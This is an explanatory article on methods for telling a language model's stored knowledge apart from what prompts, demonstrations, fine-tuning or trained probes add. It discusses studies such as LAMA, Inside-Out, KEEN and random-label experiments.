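# Separating in-context learning from fine-tuning when measuring what a language model knows

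## Why prompting and fine-tuning can both supply the answer

A large language model is a program that predicts how a given text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of writing. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Some facts from the training text end up in the weights, and the information the weights hold before a test begins is called parametric knowledge. This knowledge has no index, so an evaluator has to test the model to find out whether it holds a fact. The evaluator can give the model a prompt, which is the text it receives before it writes, or train it further and then have it answer.

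Prompting and fine-tuning can each supply part of the answer, because a prompt carries information and further training can change every weight. So when a model answers correctly, the evaluator has to work out how much of the answer was already in the model. This is important when someone has to check a developer's claim that a model no longer has some dangerous piece of knowledge.

### How a model arrives at an answer

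Models work on tokens, chunks of text that may be whole words or parts of words. A typical vocabulary has between 50,000 and 200,000 of them, as Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for non-specialists. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of these steps:

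$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

To write an answer, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Everything in the prompt therefore affects every later probability, but the weights don't change.

A prompt may include demonstrations, which are worked questions and answers placed before the test question. A prompt without demonstrations is called zero-shot. In-context learning is a change in a model's answers caused by instructions or demonstrations in the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), zero-shot prompting involves no learning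 in the traditional sense.

Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset, which Brown and colleagues say usually has thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Users rarely encounter a model that hasn't been fine-tuned to follow instructions. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may well follow a quiz question with another quiz question, whereas a model fine-tuned to follow instructions answers it. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early example. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only by fine-tuning on human data.

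### One fact, four tests

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of asking whether the World Health Organization (WHO) began in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. General knowledge can rule out a founding date a million years ago, but it hardly helps in choosing between two neighbouring years, so a model that reliably answers such questions correctly must have got the information from somewhere.

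The simplest test is a bare question, such as "In what year was the World Health Organization founded?", but even this gives the model more than the organisation's name. "In what year" specifies the type of answer, and "founded" picks out one of several events, since governments signed the organisation's constitution in 1946 and it came into force in 1948. A model that answers 1946 may know the whole history but be marked wrong because of how it interpreted "founded". In a chat product, the prompt usually also contains the operator's standing instructions, which the user does not see.

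The evaluator might put demonstrations about other facts before the question, such as the Eiffel Tower opening in 1889 and the *Titanic* sinking in 1912. These give the model a pattern to continue, a short question followed by four digits, but no hint that the answer is 1948. If the demonstrations are UNESCO, 1945, and UNICEF, 1946, they show the same format but also suggest that United Nations bodies date from just after the war. Someone who had never heard of the WHO could make a decent guess from that.

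Deeb and Roger fine-tune a model on 628 questions and test it on 157 others kept out of the training set. One of their datasets consists of major twentieth-century events and the years in which they happened. After this kind of training, an evaluator can ask the bare question and the prompt looks clean, but whatever the training added is now in the weights, where nobody can read it. The addition may be only a habit of replying with a year, or a lean towards years that were common in the training set. A careless training set can also reveal the fact indirectly. For example, an item about the first World Health Assembly, which met in 1948, nearly gives the answer away.

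The last option is to let the model write nothing. The evaluator supplies the words "The World Health Organization was founded in" and checks whether the model gives 1948 a higher probability than 1949 as the continuation. (If the tokeniser splits both years into "194" and a final digit, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the final digits.) The two candidates can't influence the model because they aren't in the prompt, but the choice of candidates still affects the score. A model that gives 90% of its probability to 1946, 2% to 1948 and 1% to 1949 passes. A model with no information about the date passes half the time. If an evaluator starts out thinking the model is equally likely to hold the fact or not, and a model that holds it always passes, then one pass only raises the odds that it holds the fact from 1:1 to 2:1, which is one reason to test hundreds of facts at a time.

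### Two errors

An evaluator can miss knowledge that the model has or credit the model with knowledge that the test supplied.

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT, a Google model that fills in a blanked-out word. For "DirectX is developed by" followed by a blank, BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the right answer, second. When "developed" was changed to "created", Microsoft came first. If the published figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, Microsoft's probability was about 11% under both wordings, while Intel's fell from about 35% to 10%. So the new verb made BERT's top answer correct without making the right answer any more probable. In sentences about the position an athlete plays, replacing "in" with "at" also raised accuracy by 23 points.

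A test can also credit a model with knowledge it lacks, most obviously when the prompt contains the answer. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which placing relevant passages before the question significantly raised BERT's scores without fine-tuning. That gain should not count as parametric knowledge. Milder help is harder to judge, because better wording, more demonstrations and some training can reveal knowledge that a test would otherwise miss, but can also give the model new information.

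GPT-3's scores on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, show how hard it can be to tell whether demonstrations draw out a model's knowledge or supply the answers. Brown and colleagues report 14.4% with no demonstrations (zero-shot), 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many, all with the same weights. Measured by the zero-shot score, GPT-3's knowledge is about a third of what the best score indicates. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3. If so, the demonstrations mostly recovered knowledge that the zero-shot test had missed. This is plausible, because demonstrations don't help equally on every dataset. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, they raised the score only from 64.3% to 71.2%. But the scores don't rule out that the demonstrations also conveyed which answers are common in WebQuestions.

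### Why a right answer looked like a lower bound

Early researchers in this field worried almost entirely about failing to detect facts that a model knows. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested BERT and other models with fill-in-the-blank sentences, using one hand-written template for each type of fact, and published the sentences as the LAMA benchmark. They noticed that some alternative templates worked better and others worse. They concluded that they were measuring a lower bound on what the models know, and argued for this by analogy with an ordinary database. If a database stores a relation as "works-For" and the user asks for "is-working-for", it returns nothing and scores zero, even though it contains the record. Jiang and colleagues adopted this interpretation and tried to tighten the bound with better prompts.

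If a model can answer correctly only when the fact is in its weights, then the facts it gets right under any prompt are a subset of the facts it holds. The number it gets right is therefore a lower bound on the number it knows. An evaluator can try as many prompts as she likes and keep the highest score, because more prompts can raise the estimate toward the true number but never above it.

All of this depends on C lying inside K, which requires that the procedure adds nothing and that lucky guesses are rare. Neither is safe to assume. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact scores 22.0% on the main part of LAMA, where the smaller BERT model scored 31.1% with the hand-written templates. For native language, for example, more than half of the right answers are French. Trying many prompts makes lucky guesses more likely. When Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as right if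 any one of forty prompts produced it, the score was 50.7%, against 31.4% when they used only the best prompt for each type of fact. They reasonably present the higher number as a ceiling on what their prompts could achieve. An average type of fact in their data had about 151 distinct answers, so forty different answers picked at random would include the right one roughly 26% of the time.

Using training facts to choose prompts raises a further doubt. The defence of this practice was that facts about different people are independent, so learning where Dante was born should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, checked this assumption against the training data that researchers were using and found that regularities in the training facts helped to predict the test facts. A higher score may then be a tighter lower bound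 on what the model knows, or it may not be a lower bound at all, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Why a bare question is not neutral

Zero-shot prompting reveals less of the answer because it uses no demonstrations or training. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a zero-shot prompt still outlines or implies the task, and that how it does so affects the result.

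A prompt can also give too little information about the task. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, such as a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person would be unsure what the table should contain. LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, makes this difficulty measurable. A model that merely continues text has no indication that the passage ends after one word, so it spreads probability over continuations that are valid English but are scored as wrong. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot. With a fill-in-the-blank format, it scored 86.4% when given several demonstrations but only 72.5% when given one, which was below its zero-shot score. GPT-3 had the same stored information about the passages each time, so the differences came from the prompts.

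Answer options help the model more than the prompt's wording does. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş et al., 2023) describes typed querying, in which the evaluator accepts only candidates of the right type, such as countries for a sentence about the smallest country in the world. This is a reasonable way to compare models with different vocabularies, but it makes guessing easier. A blind guess at the year of a twentieth-century event is right one time in a hundred, but one time in two if the evaluator offers only 1948 and 1949. When the options are printed in the prompt, as in a multiple-choice exam, the model can also use them as evidence about the question.

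Instruction training also affects the result, and it happens before the evaluator gets the model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that it improves zero-shot performance in particular. A base model and its instruction-trained descendant can therefore score very differently on the same bare question, and part of the difference may be that the instruction-trained model answers questions while the base model continues text. Anything instruction training put into the weights counts as parametric knowledge of the finished model, which is the right way to count when deciding whether that model is safe to release. But an evaluator who wants to know what the original training on raw text stored is testing the model after a round of fine-tuning whose contents the developer may never have published.

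### Information about the task and information about the fact

A procedure can add information about the task or about the fact, and only the second is a problem. An example about the Eiffel Tower can teach a model that the WHO question calls for a four-digit year, but this doesn't help it choose between 1948 and 1949. Information about the fact would help someone who had never learned the answer choose among answers of the right type. A passage on the history of the WHO gives a lot of this information, and the dates of UNESCO and UNICEF give some.

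A model can produce the right type of answer without having the fact, and it can have the fact but produce the wrong type of answer. Petroni and colleagues found that when the larger BERT model was wrong, it generally still named the right type of thing. For the developer of the JDK, a set of programming tools from Oracle, its first guesses were IBM, Intel and Microsoft. A model that replies "Geneva" to the WHO question has given the wrong type of answer, so its reply doesn't show whether it has the year.

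The line between teaching the task and supplying the answer is not sharp. If most native-language questions in a dataset have the answer French, that pattern could pass for a detail of the task, but a model that picks it up will get more facts right without having stored any of them. A test can settle such cases when a definition cannot. Deeb and Roger require that, in a control model that never learned either of two sets of facts, training on one set should not improve answers about the other. The same test works for prompts. After two demonstrations about the Eiffel Tower and the *Titanic*, a control model should still choose between 1948 and 1949 at random. If it beats chance over a few hundred such questions, the procedure is supplying answers.

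## Reading knowledge from probabilities and hidden states

An evaluator can avoid both demonstrations and further training by reading the numbers that a model computes as it produces an answer. The output probabilities show how likely the model is to write any given continuation. The hidden states are the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer computes for every token, and the model computes the probabilities from the last layer's list. A hidden state may contain information about a fact that the probabilities don't show. The evaluator can't tell by looking which numbers carry that information, so she has to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read them. As with demonstrations and fine-tuning, a correct result may then reflect what was learned from the examples rather than what the model already knew.

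### Measuring a prediction or asking about it

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of measuring what a model has learned about English. To test subject-verb agreement directly, an evaluator gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether "are" is a more probable continuation than "is". To test it by prompting, the evaluator asks the model which word is most likely to come after those words, then compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as answers. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

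They tried this on three sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model, and on three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations. The first task was to predict the last word of a sentence, using 384 simple statements about familiar things and 222 items built from news articles of March 2023, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The second tested whether the model preferred a plausible ending to an implausible one in 395 pairs, such as an archer releasing an arrow rather than an interview. The other two tasks used the same 735 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one task they showed the model a single sentence and asked whether it was good English, and in the other they showed it both and asked which was better.

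Measuring probabilities directly gave the best score in nearly every case. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when an instruction asked for them. Models that beat chance on the grammar questions did better when they saw both sentences than when they saw one. The less a prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the weaker the correlation between the model's answers and its own probabilities.

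A wrong answer to a prompt doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. To answer correctly, the model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and then report this when asked. It could fail at either step. Hu and Levy were responding to linguists who had drawn broad conclusions about what models lack from GPT-3's and ChatGPT's answers to questions about grammar. A later experiment by Song and colleagues supports Hu and Levy's caution. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated judgments about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

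One of those linguists, Katzir, argued that the distinction makes no sense for a language model. People can correct their slips when given more time, but a model computes its probabilities in full on every run, so its failures are failures of competence. That may be a fair point about theories of human language, but it matters less when looking for stored information, because a model that reliably prefers "are" in one context has the information in its weights even if it fails in another.

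Measuring probabilities directly removes the question but still requires a prompt, such as "The keys to the cabinet" or "The World Health Organization was founded in", and someone has to choose its wording. The experiments also tested grammar and plausibility, where the questions are about language itself. There is less reason to expect that asking the model when the WHO was founded would work worse than direct measurement, because that question is about the organization.

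### When the interface returns no probabilities

An outside evaluator can measure only what the developer gives access to. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from a GPT-3.5 model.

Since developers can change their terms like this, an evaluator should check the current documentation to see whether she can get the probability of an answer she supplies. Probabilities for the words the model generated, or for a few likely alternatives, are not enough, because if the reply begins with "The", they won't show how 1948 compares with 1949. Reading hidden states requires the weights, or a developer willing to run the test.

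An evaluator who cannot see the model's probabilities can estimate them by sampling many answers and counting how often each one appears. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. Counting therefore works well for likely answers but is unreliable for unlikely ones, which are the ones that matter if the model has knowledge it rarely expresses.

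### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Even with full access, a single probability is hard to interpret, because a model divides its probability among all the ways of writing an answer. "1948" and "April 1948" are both right, but the second is longer and will usually get a much lower probability.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, deal with this by defining knowledge as a ranking. They collect correct answers to a question, in various phrasings, and plausible wrong answers of the same type. They pair every correct answer with every wrong one, and the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If $A$ is the set of correct answers to question $q$, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $S$ the method of scoring, then

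$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the WHO question has two correct answers, "1948" and "April 1948", and three wrong ones, "1945", "1946" and "1949", which makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model gives "1948" a probability of 0.40, "1946" 0.30, "1949" 0.06, "April 1948" 0.02 and "1945" 0.01. "1948" is more probable than all three wrong answers, but "April 1948" is more probable than only "1945". Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so K = 4/6, or 0.67. Random ranking would give an average K of 0.5. K is 1 when every correct phrasing ranks above every wrong answer, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as perfect knowledge of the fact.

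The full definition also averages K over all paraphrases of the question, but the experiments used one wording per question to save computation. This definition is much more practical than the mutual information between a set of facts and a model's weights, which nobody can compute directly for a large model.

K is closely related to AUC, a standard measure of the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. AUC usually pools cases from many questions, while K compares only answers to the same question. A classifier could get a good pooled AUC without any information about which answer is right. The model may have some internal sign that a question is obscure, and the classifier could use that sign to predict that answers to the question will be wrong.

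K depends heavily on which wrong answers are used. Almost any model would score high if they were absurd, so Gekhman and colleagues sample the wrong answers from the model itself to get mistakes it is likely to make.

### What hidden states add to probabilities

The definition works with any score, so Gekhman and colleagues can use it to compare what they call external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, with internal scores, which use its hidden states. They say the model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

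The study uses three external scores and one internal score. The first external score is the probability of the answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The second adjusts for length by taking the geometric mean of those token probabilities. For the third, the researchers ask the model whether a proposed answer to the question is correct and take the probability of "correct" relative to "incorrect". The internal score comes from a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct.

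The test set had about 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which have open weights and were trained to follow instructions. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the Wikidata answer if it wasn't among them, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong.

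One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were as follows.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted | Model's own verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
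| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma knows this fact perfectly according to the probe's ranking, yet it would answer BMW about three times in four. But the ranking is less decisive than the 8/8 result makes it look, because the probe gives even Volvo Buses less than a 50% chance of being correct and puts Volvo above BMW Group by only 0.080 to 0.065.

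Over the whole test set, the probe gave a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external score always came from asking the model to judge a proposed answer, which worked better than measuring how likely the model was to write that answer. Hu and Levy found the reverse for grammar.

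In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the list, and in 9% of all questions the probe then ranked it above every wrong candidate. In 7.2% of all questions, it did so even though the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%. Chance would produce far fewer such cases with long lists, because a random score would rank one true answer above 200 wrong ones about once in 201 questions.

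A 40% gap in K can make only a modest difference in practice. With one true answer and 200 wrong ones, moving the true answer from 101st place to 61st raises K by 40%, from 0.50 to 0.70, but leaves 60 wrong answers ranked above it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they also added the true answer to the list, but that figure measures whether the probe can recognise a supplied answer, which is easier than producing it.

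### What the probe may have learned in training

The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, 500 for each relation, so its score could partly reflect what it learned from them. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed any training question that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was an answer in the test, or the reverse, since learning that X is married to Y would reveal who is married to Y. They chose relations whose answers are hard to guess, leaving out those such as capitals and professions, where guessing a common answer would often be correct.

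These precautions work better for facts than they would for grammar. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn to parse sentences, and would then find the grammar whether or not the model had represented it. But a probe can't compute the founding year 1948 from the words "World Health Organization" alone. If that fact wasn't in the probe's training data, the probe can only get it from the hidden state or by chance.

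But the probe may be able to guess. The correct answer to the Volvo B58 question is Volvo, which even someone who had never heard of the bus would guess. Gekhman and colleagues dropped questions that contained the database's answer, but they kept this one because the database's answer is "Volvo Buses", which isn't in the question. A probe could learn from other products that the maker's name often resembles the product's name, and this rule would also work for products it had never seen. Names also hint at nationality and period, which narrows the choice of a spouse or an author.

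The wording of the answers may also help the probe. Every correct answer in the training set matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled from the model at a high temperature, which makes unusual outputs more common. In the test, the hand-added answers again came from the database and the competing answers from the model. A probe that had only learned to prefer the database's wording would have an advantage, although that preference alone wouldn't make it rank Volvo Buses above BMW.

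The best-known check for such effects is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They trained a second probe of the same design on labels unrelated to the property under study. For parts of speech, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. The difference between the two probes' scores is called selectivity, and a low value means that a probe of this design can do almost as well on arbitrary labels.

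Random labels are too weak a control when a probe is tested on held-out facts. Random labels on one set of facts carry no information about another set, so the control probe would score at chance, and selectivity would look high even if the real probe were guessing from names. A better control keeps the suspected regularity and scrambles everything else. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the text, so one of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate the same but randomizes which questions succeed.

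Pimentel and colleagues took another approach in 2020. Their control function takes the hidden state and strips out some of its information, for example everything except the identity of the word. The quantity of interest is how much the full state adds:

$$\text{gain} = I(T; R) - I(T; c(R))$$

Here $T$ is the property, $R$ is the hidden state, $c(R)$ is the stripped version of the hidden state, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. For facts, the natural control is to score the same candidates with the question removed or the subject's name replaced. Any ranking that remains doesn't come from knowledge of the fact.

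Without a control that removes the premises, a probe's score can greatly overstate how much it detects about an inference. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested probes that classified whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The AUC was 0.962 with the premises present and still 0.817 with them removed, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. On conclusions in which two participants had swapped roles, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so in those cases the probe was detecting something about the inference.

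Voita and Titov, also in 2020, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs. Imagine that two people both have the hidden states but only one has the labels, and she has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block in full. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on. With $N$ labels in $m$ blocks, a first block of $n_1$ labels and two possible values for each label, the total cost is

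$$L = n_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sum_{i \in \text{block } j} -\log_2 p_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)$$

where $p_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the earlier blocks. A label that the probe predicts with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits instead of one. Two probes may end up equally accurate, but if one needed ten times as many examples to get there, its total will be higher, and more of its success is due to training.

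Gekhman and colleagues similarly found that their probe did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, so it wasn't learning the facts from those questions. But description length can't establish that a probe is reading the model's knowledge, because a simple rule about names is also quick to learn.

The separate training facts and hard-to-guess relations therefore rule out memorised answers, but not guessing from regularities. Gekhman and colleagues compare their probe with the model's own probabilities, which shows that it isn't just repeating them, but they don't compare it with a probe that lacks access to the facts. Two further tests would help and would take little extra work. One is to replace each hand-added answer with the database's answer to a different question about the same relation, and see how often the probe ranks that first. The other is to train the same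 probe on a model that cannot hold the facts, much as researchers test fitted prompts on a model with random weights. Without such tests, we can't tell whether part of the 40% gap is due to the probe's training.

### Facts that a model has but fails to recall

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN to estimate how much a model knows about an entity, such as Napoleon, before it writes anything. They give the model the words "This document describes Napoleon" and average the hidden states for the end of the name at three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. From this average, the probe predicts what share of questions about Napoleon the model will answer correctly.

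The KEEN experiments used 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and kept the training and test entities separate. KEEN's estimates correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. An entity's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, gave correlations of only 0.25 to 0.32. But KEEN's estimates don't show which facts a model knows about an entity such as Napoleon, and part of KEEN's success may come from recognising the kind of entity. In a variant that reads the hidden states as words, "Senator" and "Players" were among the words that raised the estimate, and the models answered more questions correctly about politicians and sports teams.

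Gottesman and Geva then fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. Average accuracy on the trained entity rose by 0.16, and KEEN's estimate rose by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, as often happens when training on new material disrupts old knowledge, but KEEN's estimates stayed roughly constant. On the 85 entities where Gottesman and Geva found this most puzzling, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the estimate rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

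This shows little on its own. Gottesman and Geva chose the 85 entities because the estimate hadn't changed in line with accuracy, and a probe that detects footballers would still detect them after the model could no longer give their birthplaces. But they also tried to recover the answers. They asked the fine-tuned model a question, copied the hidden states for the entity's name from an intermediate layer, and inserted them just before the end of the model, skipping the layers in between. Accuracy rose by 0.24, to within 0.01 of its level before fine-tuning. When they instead inserted an intermediate layer's states for the whole question near the end of the original model, accuracy rose by 0.27.

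Skipping layers involves no training or added text, so unlike a probe, it can't teach the model a birthplace. The fine-tuned model still had most of the information, but its later layers kept that information from reaching the output. An evaluator who only asked questions would have concluded that the model had lost half of what it knew about these entities.

### How much of the gap needs hidden states

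Much of the 2026 criticism of hidden-knowledge claims is about whether hidden states are needed to find the information. Villuri and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" to all 1,200. A probe on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, which looks like hidden knowledge.

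Without a probe, the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. However, the model was so biased towards "yes" that "yes" always scored higher. Subtracting from the difference a constant fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

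This doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. A constant bias towards "correct" raises every candidate's score equally, so it changes neither their order nor K. The external scores also included the model's own verdict on each answer, which is the same kind of measurement as the yes-or-no difference, and the probe still beat it for models of similar size. More knowledge may well stay hidden when a model recalls obscure facts than when it checks an argument, or some of the probe's lead in *Inside-Out* may come from the regularities described above. Villuri and colleagues do show that a comparison with the answers a model writes can enormously exaggerate hidden knowledge, and that an evaluator should try every way of reading knowledge from the output probabilities before claiming that any is hidden.

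The case against probes is stronger when they judge answers the model has written out in full. Villuri and colleagues found that ten visible features of an answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, matched or beat hidden-state probes at predicting correctness. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four attempts at each of 39 questions. It picked a correct answer for 34 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance, but a selector that used only features such as length and formatting did so for 35. *Inside-Out* is less exposed to this problem because its answers are short names.

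Other researchers have tried to predict from the question alone whether a model will answer it correctly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved such predictions by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises the more basic worry that internal states may show that a model is recalling something, but not whether what it recalls is true. When a model retrieves a wrong association, its hidden states look just like those behind a correct answer.

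Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's hidden states reveal anything about its own accuracy that another model's states don't. They trained probes to predict whether a model such as Llama would answer a question correctly, using either Llama's hidden states or those of a different model reading the same question. Over all questions, the other model's states usually worked about as well. This doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could predict Llama's success from signs that the other model would succeed.

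On the questions where the models disagreed, probes of a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than rival probes did for factual questions, but no better for mathematics. The factual advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score. It grew in the deeper layers, as one would expect if it came from retrieving stored facts. So hidden states contain something specific to what the individual model has stored, but most of a probe's accuracy on an ordinary set of questions comes from other information. The 5% isn't comparable with the 40% in *Inside-Out*, because Ashuach and colleagues were predicting success, not ranking answers.

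Evidence that models store more than they express comes from their responses as well as from probes. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses about 4 million responses from 13 models to classify facts, and concludes that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark. Many of their errors were failures to recall stored facts, especially obscure facts or ones asked about in reverse, and the models recalled some of these facts when they reasoned before answering. This method needs no hidden states or trained classifier, so it can be used on commercial models, but it depends on what the prompts and the reasoning contribute to the answers.

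## What instructions, examples and written reasoning add to an answer

Evaluators who can't read a model's hidden states have to ask it questions and mark its answers, so they need to know how much of a right answer came from the prompt. An instruction such as "reply with a year" reveals very little of the answer. Demonstrations can reveal much more, and so can the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because that reasoning becomes part of the text it continues.

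Demonstrations can convey the format of an answer, the range of possible answers and the kind of question that comes next. They can also teach a new rule for turning questions into answers. An evaluator wants the model to know the format and the kind of question, because these describe the task. The range of answers is more of a problem because it improves the model's guesses, and a rule is a problem if the model can use it to work out answers it never stored.

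### Experiments that change the labels

Researchers have mostly separated these contributions by changing the answers in the demonstrations. They usually use classification tasks, in which the model reads a text, such as a film review, and gives it a label, such as "positive" or "negative". They label the demonstrations in four main ways.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Label after a glowing review | What the model can learn from them |
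|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | kind of text, set of labels, format, the usual rule |
| Random | positive or negative, by coin toss | kind of text, set of labels, format |
| Flipped | negative | the same, plus a rule that contradicts the labels' meaning |
| Arbitrary | A | kind of text, format, and a rule whose labels mean nothing |

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared demonstrations with correct labels, demonstrations with random labels, and no demonstrations. The tests used 26 datasets, sixteen demonstrations per prompt and six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each scored in two ways. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by at most about five points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, so most of the benefit of demonstrations didn't depend on correct labels. For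 GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, multiple-choice demonstrations with only wrong labels still gave 97% of the benefit of correct ones.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores much more. When Min and colleagues replaced the texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models had to produce the label themselves. Demonstrations with only texts or only labels worked about as well as none, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned to link reviews with labels in their original training, and used the demonstrations to identify the task.

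If that is right, an evaluator can get most of the benefit of demonstrations from a prompt that contains no correct pairings. But there are exceptions that the averages don't show. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news, and its score in classification fell by nearly 10 points when every label was wrong.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish recognising a task, which a model can do with random labels, from learning one, which it has to do when the labels are meaningless symbols. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of different sizes on 16 datasets. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples, but using larger models or more examples did not improve the score much.

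With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly however many examples they saw. Large models kept improving, and with sixteen examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well as they did with correct labels. Because the models already associated "0" with "negative", Pan and colleagues had to reassign the symbols at random for every test question. They acknowledge that a model might succeed by translating the symbols back into concepts it knows, which would be a sophisticated kind of recognition. Either way, demonstrations can teach a large model more than a small one, so a prompt that didn't help GPT-J may still help a larger model.

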